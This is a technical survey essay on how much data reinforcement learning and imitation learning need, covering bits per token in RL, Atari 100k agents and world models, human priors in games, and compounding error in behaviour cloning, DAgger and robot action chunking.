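Language models get far less information per token from reinforcement learning than from pretraining. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that, late in pretraining, each token of text gives a model about 3 bits of new information. As a check, Ord divides GPT-4's storage capacity, roughly 3 × 10¹³ bits, by its roughly 10¹³ training tokens and also gets 3. A reinforcement learning attempt at a hard math problem takes more than 10,000 tokens and ends in a pass or fail, which gives at most one bit, or less than 0.0001 bits per token. On tasks that take a million tokens, the figure is at most a millionth of a bit per token.

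Ord notes that these are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less from either kind of training. A reward that scores partial success could carry more than one bit, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. He adds that the bits differ in value, because whether a model succeeded at a task is nearly always relevant to that task, while a lot of internet text is of little use to anyone.

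The main reply to Ord's argument builds on the last caveat. Next-token training rewards a model for predicting everything in a text, including details irrelevant to the task. A 10,000-token demonstration contains about 10,000 bits at Thinking Machines' typical figure of one bit per token, but perhaps only a few of them determine whether the answer is right. A pass/fail reward carries little information, but all of it concerns success. A pretrained model may also need only a few bits, because it already has most of the skills the task requires.

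In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how few bits are enough to improve a language model's reasoning. They froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters, and adjusted only 13 numbers, or 208 bits in total, while training on grade-school math problems. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%, and supervised training of the same 13 numbers on written solutions raised it to 83%. When they trained on harder problems, adjusting 13 numbers raised the average score on six math tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, and training the whole model raised it to 55.2%.

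This is good evidence that some large improvements require very little information. The size of the improvement on grade-school math is less certain, because the paper's comparison across six tests takes the untrained model's score on those problems, 88.2%, from another team. Morris and colleagues also note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, in which case the later training may mostly have brought out an existing ability. For this reason, Thinking Machines used a Llama model for its own experiments on the same grade-school problems.

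The experiment also shows that reinforcement learning can take many attempts to supply even the little information a pretrained model may need. It used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the data, for a total of 90,000 attempts. The 208 bits therefore average about 0.002 bits per attempt.

The reply also depends on the model succeeding some of the time. An agent that succeeds half the time gets nearly 50,000 times as much information per attempt as the random guesser on the lock. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay from June 2026, Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI companies buy so many expert demonstrations because a model can't learn through reinforcement learning without some chance of finding the right answer. GRPO then has the model attempt each task hundreds to thousands of times, while a student might practise a problem once or twice.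 Patel adds that this inefficiency can still be worthwhile, because a company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of uses.

Ord suspects that the shortage of information makes the improvements from reinforcement learning narrow. Pretraining improved models on thousands of subjects nobody had specifically chosen, but he expects reinforcement learning to improve them mainly on the tasks it targets. Counting bits can't settle whether he is right, because the count doesn't show how widely a learned skill will transfer.

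He also estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from using 100 times more computation when a model answers questions. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin. The number of bits learned per episode wouldn't explain such a ratio by itself. If each bit always took 10,000 times more computation than in pretraining, every improvement would take more computation by the same factor, but returns wouldn't diminish any faster. They would diminish faster only if the computation per bit rose during training, which could happen as episodes get longer and still end in a single pass or fail.

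## How far better algorithms have cut the number of interactions

Atari video games provide the longest record of how many interactions reinforcement learning needs, because researchers have trained agents on the same games for more than a decade. The usual starting point is DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN). According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the 2015 version learned 49 games from only the screen image and the score. It trained on 200 million frames of each game, or more than 38 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. DQN chose an action every fourth frame, so it used 50 million interactions per game.

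### The two-hour test

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) introduced a much smaller budget of 100,000 interactions with each of 26 games. That is 111 minutes of play, 500 times less than DQN had. Researchers compare the results with the scores of a professional game tester, who had about two hours to practise, according to Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*. To make different games comparable, they convert each score:

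normalised score = (agent − random player) / (tester − random player)

An agent that matches a random player gets 0, and one that matches the tester gets 1. In Breakout, a random player scores 1.7 points and the tester 30.5, so an agent with 16.1 points gets 0.5.

The table shows six agents' results after 100,000 interactions. The figures come from Schwarzer and colleagues, *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), and *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

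| Agent | Year | Mean | Median | Games above the tester, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 2 |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 1.95 | 1.09 | 14 |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | 1.12 | 0.49 | 9 |
| BBF | 2023 | 2.25 | 0.92 | 12 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 2.43 | 1.29 | 15 |
| Agent of Chen and colleagues | 2026 | 1.80 | 1.05 | 14 |

A median of 1.29 means that on half of the games, EfficientZero V2 scored at least about 1.29 times as far above random play as the tester did. The mean is less informative because a few easy games can dominate it. Breakout, Demon Attack and Boxing account for almost half of BBF's mean, and BBF beat the tester on only 12 games. In Private Eye, where the tester scored 69,571, no agent in Wang and colleagues' comparison reached 1,000. Many papers therefore also report the *interquartile mean*, which averages the middle half of all runs. On that measure,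 BBF scored 1.05 in 2023 and Chen and colleagues' agent scored 1.07 in 2026.

Progress on this test has slowed. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still called EfficientZero V2 the state of the art. Chen and colleagues report a lower mean and median than EfficientZero V2's, though they left it out of their comparison.

The total saving is still large. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that DQN reached a mean of 2.20 and a median of 0.96 after the full 200 million frames, and that EfficientZero, the agent the paper introduces, achieved similar results with 500 times less data. Schwarzer and colleagues found that BBF also roughly matched DQN with 500 times less data, even on 29 games outside the test. The saving is smaller when compared with Rainbow, a stronger agent that combines six improvements to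 DQN. BBF needed one million interactions to match what Rainbow achieved with 20 million.

The test also leaves out some of the hardest problems. Its 26 games don't require advanced exploration or memory, as Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) note in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, so most of them probably have a short effective horizon. On a harder set of Atari games, *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) still used 200 million frames per game.

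### Reusing old experience

DQN learns an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows if the agent takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. Each update moves the estimate towards a target:

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions available there. The target depends on the reward and next state that followed the action, not on the policy that chose it, so DQN can learn from steps recorded under an old policy, which the policy gradient cannot do. DQN stores its steps in a *replay buffer* and trains on random batches from it. *Endpoint Replay* (2026) gives a typical buffer size of one million steps.

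The *replay ratio*, the number of updates per interaction, is 0.25 for DQN and 8 for BBF. With batches of 32 steps, DQN uses each recorded step about eight times on average, and BBF about 256 times.

On the lock, replaying past experience halves the number of episodes but doesn't shorten the search for the first reward. Suppose a Q-learner pulls levers at random and opens the lock after about a million episodes. One pass through that episode in order raises the value of the correct lever only at step 20, because the update at every earlier step still uses an old estimate of 0. If the learner then discards the episode, it has to reach step 20 again before it can learn anything about step 19. That takes another 524,288 episodes on average, and each earlier step takes half as many as the one after it, for a total of 2.1 million episodes including the first million. A learner with a replay buffer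 can go through the first successful episode 20 times instead, so it doesn't need a second success.

Heavy reuse of data also spreads errors. The highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. If all 18 joystick actions are equally good, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest is 1.8 points too high on average. That error then enters the target for the previous step. An agent that keeps playing will try the overrated action and find that it scores less than estimated, but the more updates the agent makes per interaction, the further the error spreads before then.

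Chen and colleagues describe a related loop. When an action earns a reward, the network also tends to raise its estimate for the same action in the similar-looking next state, which in turn raises the target for the first state. If the agent replays that step repeatedly, the value can climb towards r/(1 − γ), which is 100 times the reward when γ is 0.99. When they trained their agent on four games with replay ratios from 1 to 8, it kept improving on Bank Heist up to 8, did best on Alien and Amidar with moderate reuse, and did best on Breakout with little reuse.

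### Larger networks and regular resets

A network that trains intensively on its first few thousand steps tends to fit them too closely and then adapt poorly to later ones, a problem researchers call *loss of plasticity*. Larger networks have improved most other areas of machine learning, but they can make this problem worse. Schwarzer and colleagues found that simply widening the network of SR-SPR, BBF's predecessor, made its performance collapse.

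BBF gets around this by partly erasing its network every 40,000 updates. It resets the last layers to random values and moves the earlier ones halfway towards random values. BBF keeps the replay buffer through each reset, so the network can relearn from everything the agent has seen instead of staying fitted to its earliest data. BBF also uses *weight decay*, which shrinks the parameters to discourage overfitting, and trains the network to predict its own future internal representations. With these measures, a 15-layer network four times the usual width became an advantage. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ranks the larger network as the most important ingredient, followed by the high replay ratio and the resets.

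The 2026 experiment by Feigenbaum and colleagues suggests that the benefit of adding parameters depends on how they are arranged. At a replay ratio of 2, BBF had an interquartile mean of 0.84. A single network with about five times as many parameters scored 0.72, while an agent that averaged the estimates of five separate networks of the original size scored 0.96. Averaging reduces the noise that makes the highest estimate too high. The averaging agent was more sample-efficient than BBF but took about eight times as much computing time.

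### Practising in a learned model

A *world model* is a network that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and an action. It saves interactions because the agent can do its trial and error inside the model, and needs the real game only to collect data for the model (Kim, 2026, *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*).

SimPLe, the agent from the paper that introduced the two-hour test, learned to predict the game's video and trained its policy on the predictions. It beat Rainbow and PPO even when they had twice as many interactions. Ye and colleagues cite later work in which Rainbow, once tuned to learn from few interactions, did about as well as SimPLe, so SimPLe's result was weaker evidence for world models than it first seemed.

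*Simulus* (Cohen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents its agent as a combination of known improvements. The agent repeats four steps. It plays the real game, learns to compress each screen into a short list of tokens, trains a world model to predict the next tokens and the reward, and trains its policy in imagined episodes that start from recorded moments. The policy learns by REINFORCE with a baseline, which needs new episodes after each update, but imagined episodes require computation instead of interactions. The agent reached an interquartile mean of 0.99, which Cohen and colleagues report as the best result for a world-model agent that doesn't plan ahead while playing.

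MuZero, on which EfficientZero builds, does plan ahead. Before each action it searches through possible sequences of actions in its model, spending more effort on the promising ones, and then trains its policy to match the result of the search. With only 100,000 interactions, plain MuZero had a median score of 0.23. EfficientZero raised this to 1.09 with three changes:

- MuZero's model learns only from rewards, values and search results, which carry little information per step. EfficientZero also trains the model's predicted next state to match the state it computes from the real next screen, which supplies hundreds of numbers per step.
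- It predicts the total reward over the next few steps instead of the reward at each one. In Pong, it is easy to see that a motionless player will miss the ball, but hard to say in exactly which frame the point will be lost.
- It uses fewer of the recorded rewards from old episodes, which reflect an outdated policy, and estimates the rest by searching with the current model.

An agent that maximises the reward predicted by a world model will also exploit the model's errors. Suppose a model of the lock wrongly gives each pull in the dead state a 1% chance of a reward of 1, and the agent has not yet opened the lock. In the model, the best policy is to pull a wrong lever at step 1 and stay in the dead state for the other 19 pulls, for an expected reward of 0.19. In the real lock, this policy earns nothing. The agent can correct the model by trying the policy and recording the result, so these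 methods alternate between acting in the real environment and practising in the model.

Prediction errors also build up over many steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time has only a 46% chance of getting 15 in a row right. DreamerV3 predicts 15 steps ahead, which Wang and colleagues suspect is too many. Their EfficientZero V2 uses its model to re-evaluate old experience, but relies on the recorded rewards early in training, when the model is poor, and for recent experience, whose records are still up to date.

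A model cannot reliably predict a reward that the agent has never seen, so exploration remains a problem. EfficientZero V2 and DreamerV3 both scored 0 in Freeway, where the player earns a point only after crossing a busy road, perhaps because they never got across. To encourage exploration, Simulus uses four separate predictors of the next screen and gives the agent a bonus for going where they disagree. Cohen and colleagues found that the bonus helped even when the agent had few interactions, although it could have wasted them on irrelevant parts of the game.

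Kim tested how much a model can learn from 100,000 steps recorded from an expert agent, so that exploration was not an issue. The expert had trained for hundreds of millions of interactions. Policies trained entirely inside the resulting model reached a median of 77% of the expert's score. In some games larger models were less accurate, but this no longer happened when Kim trained one model on all 26 games together.

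### Why people learn faster

The Atari tester had two hours to practise, but people can learn a simple game much faster. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, gave forty people a small platform game with no instructions and no feedback until they finished it. They took just under a minute on average, or about 3,000 action inputs. A reinforcement learning agent with a curiosity bonus needed about 4 million. When the researchers replaced the pictures with uninformative textures and left the rest of the game unchanged, another forty people needed about 6,500 inputs, and the agent again needed about 4 million.

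For their main experiment, Dubey and colleagues built a larger game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and enemies. They made versions that each kept players from using one kind of prior knowledge. A separate group of 120 people recruited online played each version for up to 30 minutes.

| Change to the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different states visited |
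|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders require an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects look like plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| As with empty space above, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
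| Objects look like plain blocks, among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All of these visual clues hidden at once | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

Turning gravity sideways or reversing the arrow keys raised the time to about three minutes. The most general knowledge was the most useful, namely that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. Knowing what a key or a spike is mattered less, though it did direct the search. In the original game nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 people did so when both were plain blocks. The misleading pictures made the game harder than giving players no information, as the wrongly labelled levers did with the lock.

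To check that the altered versions weren't simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues trained their agent on similarly altered versions of the small game, since the large one was too hard for it. Hiding what objects were, where they were, or which surfaces could support the player did not significantly change the number of interactions the agent needed, but removing visual similarity nearly doubled it. They attribute this to the agent's convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole screen, so even an agent that learns from scratch starts with a built-in preference for similarity.

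People took 11 times as long to finish the fully masked game as the original, which means that much of their speed on the original came from knowledge they already had. An agent without that knowledge has to learn it through interactions. The true factor may be higher than 11, because many players gave up on the masked version.

Prior knowledge may not explain the whole gap between people and the agent. In the small game, the agent still needed about 600 times as many inputs as people who saw uninformative textures. Those people still knew how falling and arrow keys work and that games have goals, so the experiment can't separate the effect of this knowledge from the effect of a better way of learning. The agent also dates from 2018, before most of the improvements in the Atari results.

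Prior knowledge can also stop people from exploring. In another small game, thirty people went straight to a princess, assuming she was the goal, and missed rewards hidden elsewhere. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

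## How small copying errors grow over a long task

A policy trained to copy an expert doesn't have to search for reward, but it also isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes. One mistake can therefore take it to an unfamiliar state, where it is more likely to make another. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

### From one slip to a lost episode

Consider a task of H steps that pays one point for every step on which the agent is still on the expert's path. In each state the expert visits, the clone picks a wrong action with probability ε. In the worst case, it never recovers from its first slip. A slip at step t then costs the remaining H − t + 1 points, and adding this up over all steps gives an expected loss of at most

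ε · [H + (H − 1) + … + 1] = ε · H(H + 1)/2 ≈ H²ε/2

In the best case, the clone returns to the path at the next step. It then loses one point per slip, and the expected loss is Hε.

For H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the clone loses 4.9 points on average if it never recovers and 0.1 points if it always does. The first figure is slightly below the formula's 5 because the clone can leave the path for good only once. Doubling the task to 200 steps nearly quadruples the first loss, to 18.8 points, but only doubles the second, to 0.2. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved the general result in 2010. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates it as a loss at most on the order of min{H, εH²}. Ross and Bagnell also showed that cloning can lose this much, so knowing ε alone cannot give a better guarantee.

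The lock gives a reward only at the end, so a clone can lose at most 1, and its loss grows roughly like Hε. A clone that pulls the wrong lever 1% of the time opens the 20-step lock in 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% of episodes, but a 200-step version in only 13%. To reach 82% on the longer lock, it would need an error rate of 0.1%.

It is less clear why a clone of the lock expert would make any mistakes. One recording shows all 20 correct levers, so a learner can copy the expert perfectly by storing them. One recorded episode is also enough to solve the example behind the quadratic bound, according to *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021). The number of demonstrations does not appear in Ross and Bagnell's argument. Their bound gives how much performance is lost for a given ε, but not how ε depends on the number of demonstrations, which much of the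 later work studies.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation. It works as follows:

1. Train a first policy by cloning the expert's recordings.
2. Run this policy in the environment and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would have taken in each of these states.
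4. Add the states and the expert's answers to the training data, and keep the old data.
5. Train a new policy on everything, and go back to step 2.

The policy now trains on the states its own mistakes lead to. How much this helps depends on how bad a single mistake is, which theorists measure by the *recoverability* parameter:

μ = max [Q*(s, expert's action) − Q*(s, a)]

Q*(s, a) is the expected total reward if the agent takes action a in state s and the expert makes all later decisions. The maximum is over all states and actions, so μ is the most expected reward the agent can lose through one wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

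The learner's total shortfall is the sum of what each of its actions gives up in this sense. A wrong action gives up at most μ, so the shortfall is at most μ times the expected number of wrong actions, or

μHε

Here ε is the error rate in the states the learner reaches, not those the expert reaches. In the 100-step task, μ is 1 if the expert can get back on the path at once, and the bound is 0.1 points. If nobody can recover, μ is as high as 100 and the bound is 10, no better than cloning's. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) also describes the improvement as μH in place of H². *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that without recoverability DAgger cannot beat cloning in the worst case. On the lock, the expert's advice in the dead state is useless because neither lever helps there.

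DAgger also requires an expert to stay available during training and a half-trained policy to act in the environment. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used a variant in which the expert corrects only failed episodes, here of a simulated furniture-assembly task. For each failure, they picked by hand the step where the expert should take over, reset the simulation to that step, and recorded the correction. Each policy went through three rounds of 40 corrections, in addition to its 200 original demonstrations. This took so much work that they tested only five settings instead of the 15 in their other experiments.

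The work is much easier when the expert is a program, such as a policy trained with extra information in a simulator or, for language models, a stronger model. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained experts that could see the exact state of a simulated walking body, then used them to teach policies that saw only the last three observations. DAgger gave the best results on all three tasks and took less time than reinforcement learning from the same observations. Cloning did about as well on the easiest task, a simple two-legged walker, but worse on the dog and the humanoid.

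### When a longer task costs nothing extra

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was the standard argument for using DAgger instead of cloning. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that ordinary cloning can do much better than the bound suggests. Their analysis counts episodes that contain a mistake rather than individual mistakes.

The same error rate can lead to very different losses, depending on how the mistakes are spread across episodes. Suppose a clone is wrong on 0.1% of steps in a 100-step task and cannot recover. If the mistakes are independent, about 9.5% of episodes contain at least one, and the clone loses 4.9 points on average. If they are all concentrated in the same episodes, one episode in a thousand is entirely wrong and the rest are perfect, so the average loss is 0.1 points.

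Until their first disagreement, the clone and a deterministic expert pass through the same states. The share of episodes with a disagreement is therefore the same whichever of them is in control, and distribution shift does not affect it. If R is the highest total reward an episode can give, the clone loses at most R times this share. A learner can keep the share small by fitting whole episodes. The usual cloning loss already does this, because the log-probabilities of the actions in an episode add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence. Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

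J(expert) − J(clone) ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

J is the expected total reward, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and n is the number of recorded demonstrations. The bound does not include the horizon, so with a million candidate policies, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, about 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a loss below 0.1 whether the task has 20 steps or 2,000.

The guarantee has several conditions:

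- **The total reward must stay in a fixed range.** If every step can pay a point, then R = H and the loss can grow in proportion to the horizon, though still not to its square.
- **The expert's policy must be among the candidates.** The learner's network has to be able to reproduce what the expert does from the information the learner has.
- **The same parameters must serve every step.** If each step has its own separate rule, ln|Π| grows with H. With a point at stake on every step, the quadratic growth then returns.
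- **The expert must be deterministic.** If it acts randomly, the loss shrinks with 1/√n instead of 1/n. With a point at stake on every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with H².

The lock violates the third condition because each added step doubles the number of possible patterns. The guarantee is therefore weak for the lock, even though one recording is enough in practice.

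When the conditions hold, no method that asks the expert for more advice can do better in general, even if each mistake lowers the score by only one point. Foster and colleagues still expect such advice to help in particular cases. In one of their examples, the expert's first action follows a very complicated random rule, but correcting a bad first action is easy. Cloning has to learn the complicated rule, whereas DAgger can ignore it and learn the correction. When each step has its own rule, the bound for DAgger can also have μ in place of R.

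Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on Walker2d, in which a simulated figure learns to walk, and on the Atari game BeamRider. The expert in both was a trained neural network. The clone had the same architecture, so it could represent the expert exactly, but it started from new random parameters. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the reward so that the expert always averaged 1. The clone's loss did not grow noticeably with the horizon, and on BeamRider it fell slightly, perhaps because longer episodes contain more training examples.

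However, when a small language model had to complete a sequence of brackets in the right order, the clone did worse on longer sequences given the same number of demonstrations. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert's task becoming harder, and the size of the expert network's weights did increase with length. The effect was milder in a simple driving game. The experiments are good evidence that length alone does not hurt cloning, but they were set up to meet the theorem's conditions.

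### When the learner cannot match the expert

Theorists call it *misspecification* when none of the learner's candidate policies matches the expert. This is common in practice. For example, a human driver may hear a siren that the camera does not record, or a robot operator may remember something that happened a minute ago. More demonstrations won't remove these errors.

The loss can again depend on task length when no candidate matches the expert exactly (misspecification). Foster and colleagues note that if even the best candidate is wrong on a fraction ε of steps, a clone trained only to minimise mismatched actions can lose about RHε. They also prove that cloning with the log loss avoids the factor H if the best candidate is close to the expert over whole episodes, which is a stronger requirement than being right on most steps.

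Song and colleagues trained learners to imitate experts that saw the simulator's exact state, which the learners could not fully work out from their observations. They varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps. After correcting for task length and the average error in predicting the expert's actions, they found that the clone's loss still rose strongly with the horizon, while DAgger's rose less. Foster and colleagues had found almost no such rise on similar tasks, so Song and colleagues suggest that misspecification matters more than having too few demonstrations.

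This is a reasonable interpretation, but the comparison runs across two papers with different tasks. The training loss was also different. Song and colleagues minimised the squared error of the actions, while the horizon-free guarantee is for the log loss. (Foster and colleagues did find similar results with both losses on Walker2d.)

Asking the expert more questions does not fully solve the problem either. Song and colleagues added random noise to the motors, which made the current state harder for the learner to work out. At the higher noise levels, reinforcement learning outperformed DAgger. DAgger had to copy an expert that relied on more information, while reinforcement learning could search for a policy that worked with the available observations.

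The expert that performs a task best isn't always the best one to learn from. Song and colleagues trained several experts with different amounts of motor noise, then used each to teach a learner in an environment with a noise level of 0.2. Some experts trained with more noise produced better learners than the expert trained at 0.2, by a large margin for the humanoid and a small one for the dog. This is probably because those experts acted similarly in similar states, so a learner that confused two such states made smaller mistakes.

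### Exponential growth with continuous actions

Many robots choose a number, such as an angle or a force, instead of picking an action from a list. A clone will almost never match the expert's number exactly, so it disagrees with the expert from the first step, and counting the episodes with a disagreement is useless. An analysis has to track the size of the error and whether it shrinks or grows.

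One might expect trouble only in systems that are hard to control, such as a pole balanced on a fingertip. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that it can also happen in *stable* systems, where the effect of any small disturbance dies out exponentially. In their examples, the system is stable when left alone and also when the expert controls it. Any learner that produces a "simple" policy nevertheless has an error of at least the order of

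1.05ᴴ · ε

up to a ceiling. Here ε is the best error achievable on the expert's own states. A simple policy is smooth, looks only at the current state, and is either deterministic or adds the same kind of noise everywhere. Over 100 steps, 1.05ᴴ is about 130, and over 200 steps it is about 17,000. The result covers every method that learns only from the demonstrations, including those that also see the reward.

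The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. Each has two coordinates, and the expert's recordings show movement only along the second. Without control, the first system is stable because of how its two coordinates affect each other. The expert cancels the second coordinate's effect on the first, then controls the first coordinate directly. The recordings show the cancellation but not the direct control, so a clone that copies only what they show removes a stabilising influence without replacing it.

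The clone therefore has to guess how to react to a deviation x in the first coordinate. Suppose it adds a correction of a·x. In one version of the example, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.5 + a in the first system and by a − 0.875 in the second. The first expert uses a = −1.5 and the second uses a = 0.875, so each removes the deviation in one step. But no single value of a shrinks the deviation in both systems. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, makes it 19% larger at each step in either system, so an error of 0.001 grows to 0.03 after 20 steps and to almost 1 after 40. To ensure an initial error, Simchowitz and colleagues sometimes start the episode in a region where the expert's action follows a complicated curve that no learner can copy exactly.

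When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a system, the clone's error in use rose during training even as its error on held-out demonstrations fell. In the long run, random actions did better than every learned policy because the system damped them. Someone who tests robot policies only on recorded data could therefore pick a worse one.

The proof also shows what a policy needs to avoid this growth in error. Suppose x is multiplied at each step by either 1.1 or −1.1, and the learner does not know which. A correction of −1.1x removes the deviation in the first case, and +1.1x removes it in the second. A policy that alternates between them always succeeds within two steps, although the deviation may first grow by a factor of 2.2. A policy with memory can infer the sign after one step, and one that picks a correction at random each time eventually succeeds. None of these policies is "simple"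 as defined, because they depend on time or history, or use randomness that varies with the state.

*Diffusion policies*, which generate actions by gradually removing noise and can represent several distinct options, also did better than plain cloning in the simulation. But if the system is unstable without the expert, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that there are tasks on which no policy of any kind can avoid exponential error growth using only the expert's ordinary demonstrations. They show that cloning works in this case if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's path.

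An easy way to make demonstrations cover more situations is to add random noise to the expert's actions while recording, so that the data show how the expert corrects small deviations. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that this can keep errors from growing exponentially, without consulting the expert again. In their test on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, adding noise worked about as well as more complex methods that use repeated rounds of expert input. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger, one of those methods, sometimes did worse than noise because its early policies performed so badly that they generated poor training data.

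### Why robots do better when they look less often

Most current robot policies use *action chunking*, which means they predict a sequence of perhaps 10 or 20 actions from one observation and carry out all or part of it before observing again. The robot reacts more slowly but usually succeeds more often. The traditional explanation is that, in a task of H steps, a policy that chooses actions only every k steps has H/k chances to go wrong instead of H.

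The stability results suggest another explanation. If small deviations die out on their own, a robot that doesn't react to them is safer than one that reacts wrongly. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues prove that sufficiently long action chunks keep errors from growing exponentially when the system is stable without feedback from the policy. They argue that many robot arms meet this condition because a fast built-in controller moves the arm to whatever position the policy outputs.

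*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) tests the traditional explanation with a *delayed policy*. This policy decides at every step, so it doesn't shorten the task, but it bases each decision on an observation from several steps earlier. The paper also tests a version that picks the delay at random at each step. The table shows success rates in percent on simulated tasks.

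| Tasks | Latest observation, one action | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 household tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On the Libero tasks, a fixed delay did about as well as chunks or better, so making fewer decisions cannot explain the improvement there. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that an older observation is likely to be closer to what the demonstrations show, because errors have had less time to build up. They also prove that in smooth, deterministic systems, the error of a policy that uses the latest state can grow like 2ᴴ over H steps. Chunks and delays of length k both reduce the bound to (k + 1)^(H/k), so chunks have no advantage over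 delays in this analysis. For 100 steps and k = 10, the bound is about 26 billion instead of 10³⁰, though neither number is a useful forecast for a real robot.

The other reason is that people's actions depend on more than the current picture. In one task, the demonstrators moved the robot's hand to a drawer handle and then paused for several steps before pulling. The picture doesn't change during the pause, so a policy given only the latest picture cannot determine how long it has been waiting. An observation from before the pause in effect contains this information.

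On the harder tasks in the lower part of the table, a fixed delay was not enough. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest of the improvement to averaging. A chunking policy learns to predict each action from many earlier observations, and using all these predictions makes it less sensitive to errors in any one of them. The random delay also uses all these predictions, and it came close to chunking on every task.

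Zeng and colleagues emphasize the expert's memory more. They wrote a program that assembled furniture using only its two most recent observations, the same two the policy saw. Policies trained on its demonstrations did best when they took a new observation after every step. When the program was changed to pause and repeat movements according to a hidden plan, chunks regained their usual advantage. The policy often got stuck in loops, such as repeatedly lining up a table leg without inserting it. DAgger-style corrections fixed ordinary mistakes such as missed insertions but not these loops, because the corrections contained the same hidden plan.

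With a longer memory, the policies worked best with shorter chunks of actions. After training on 1,000 demonstrations from the program with the hidden plan, the best policy saw 12 to 20 past observations, carried out fewer than four actions at a time, and succeeded in 93.2% of attempts. The best policy that saw only two observations used chunks of six actions and succeeded in 90.6%. On a real robot that had to shake a single pill out of a bottle, short chunks also worked better than long ones when the policy had a longer memory.

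These results seem to conflict with others. Lazzati and colleagues found little relation between how much a task's demonstrations depended on the past and how much chunking helped. They also report that policies given a full history usually perform very poorly. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues found that chunks helped even when the expert had no memory. The amount of data may explain much of the difference. When Zeng and colleagues used only 100 demonstrations, chunks of four actions were best even for the expert without a hidden plan, but this advantage nearly disappeared above 200 demonstrations. Each Libero task comes with only 50. With so few, the policy makes larger errors and has seen fewer of the states those errors lead to, and a long history is harder to learn from.

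The stability explanation also depends on whether deviations die out. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) changed one action slightly at many points in 12 simulated robot tasks and replayed the rest of the recorded actions. Most measurements were too small or too noisy to classify. Among the rest, the deviation grew more often than it shrank, and letting the policy look again at each step rarely made it clearly shrink. Growth was typically slow. In three tasks, the median rate was about 1% to 2% a step, enough to make a deviation a quarter to a half larger over 24 steps. These results give little support to the idea that chunks work because robots are naturally stable, but they don't rule it out, since so many measurements were unclear and all the tasks were simulated.

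### When the classic account holds

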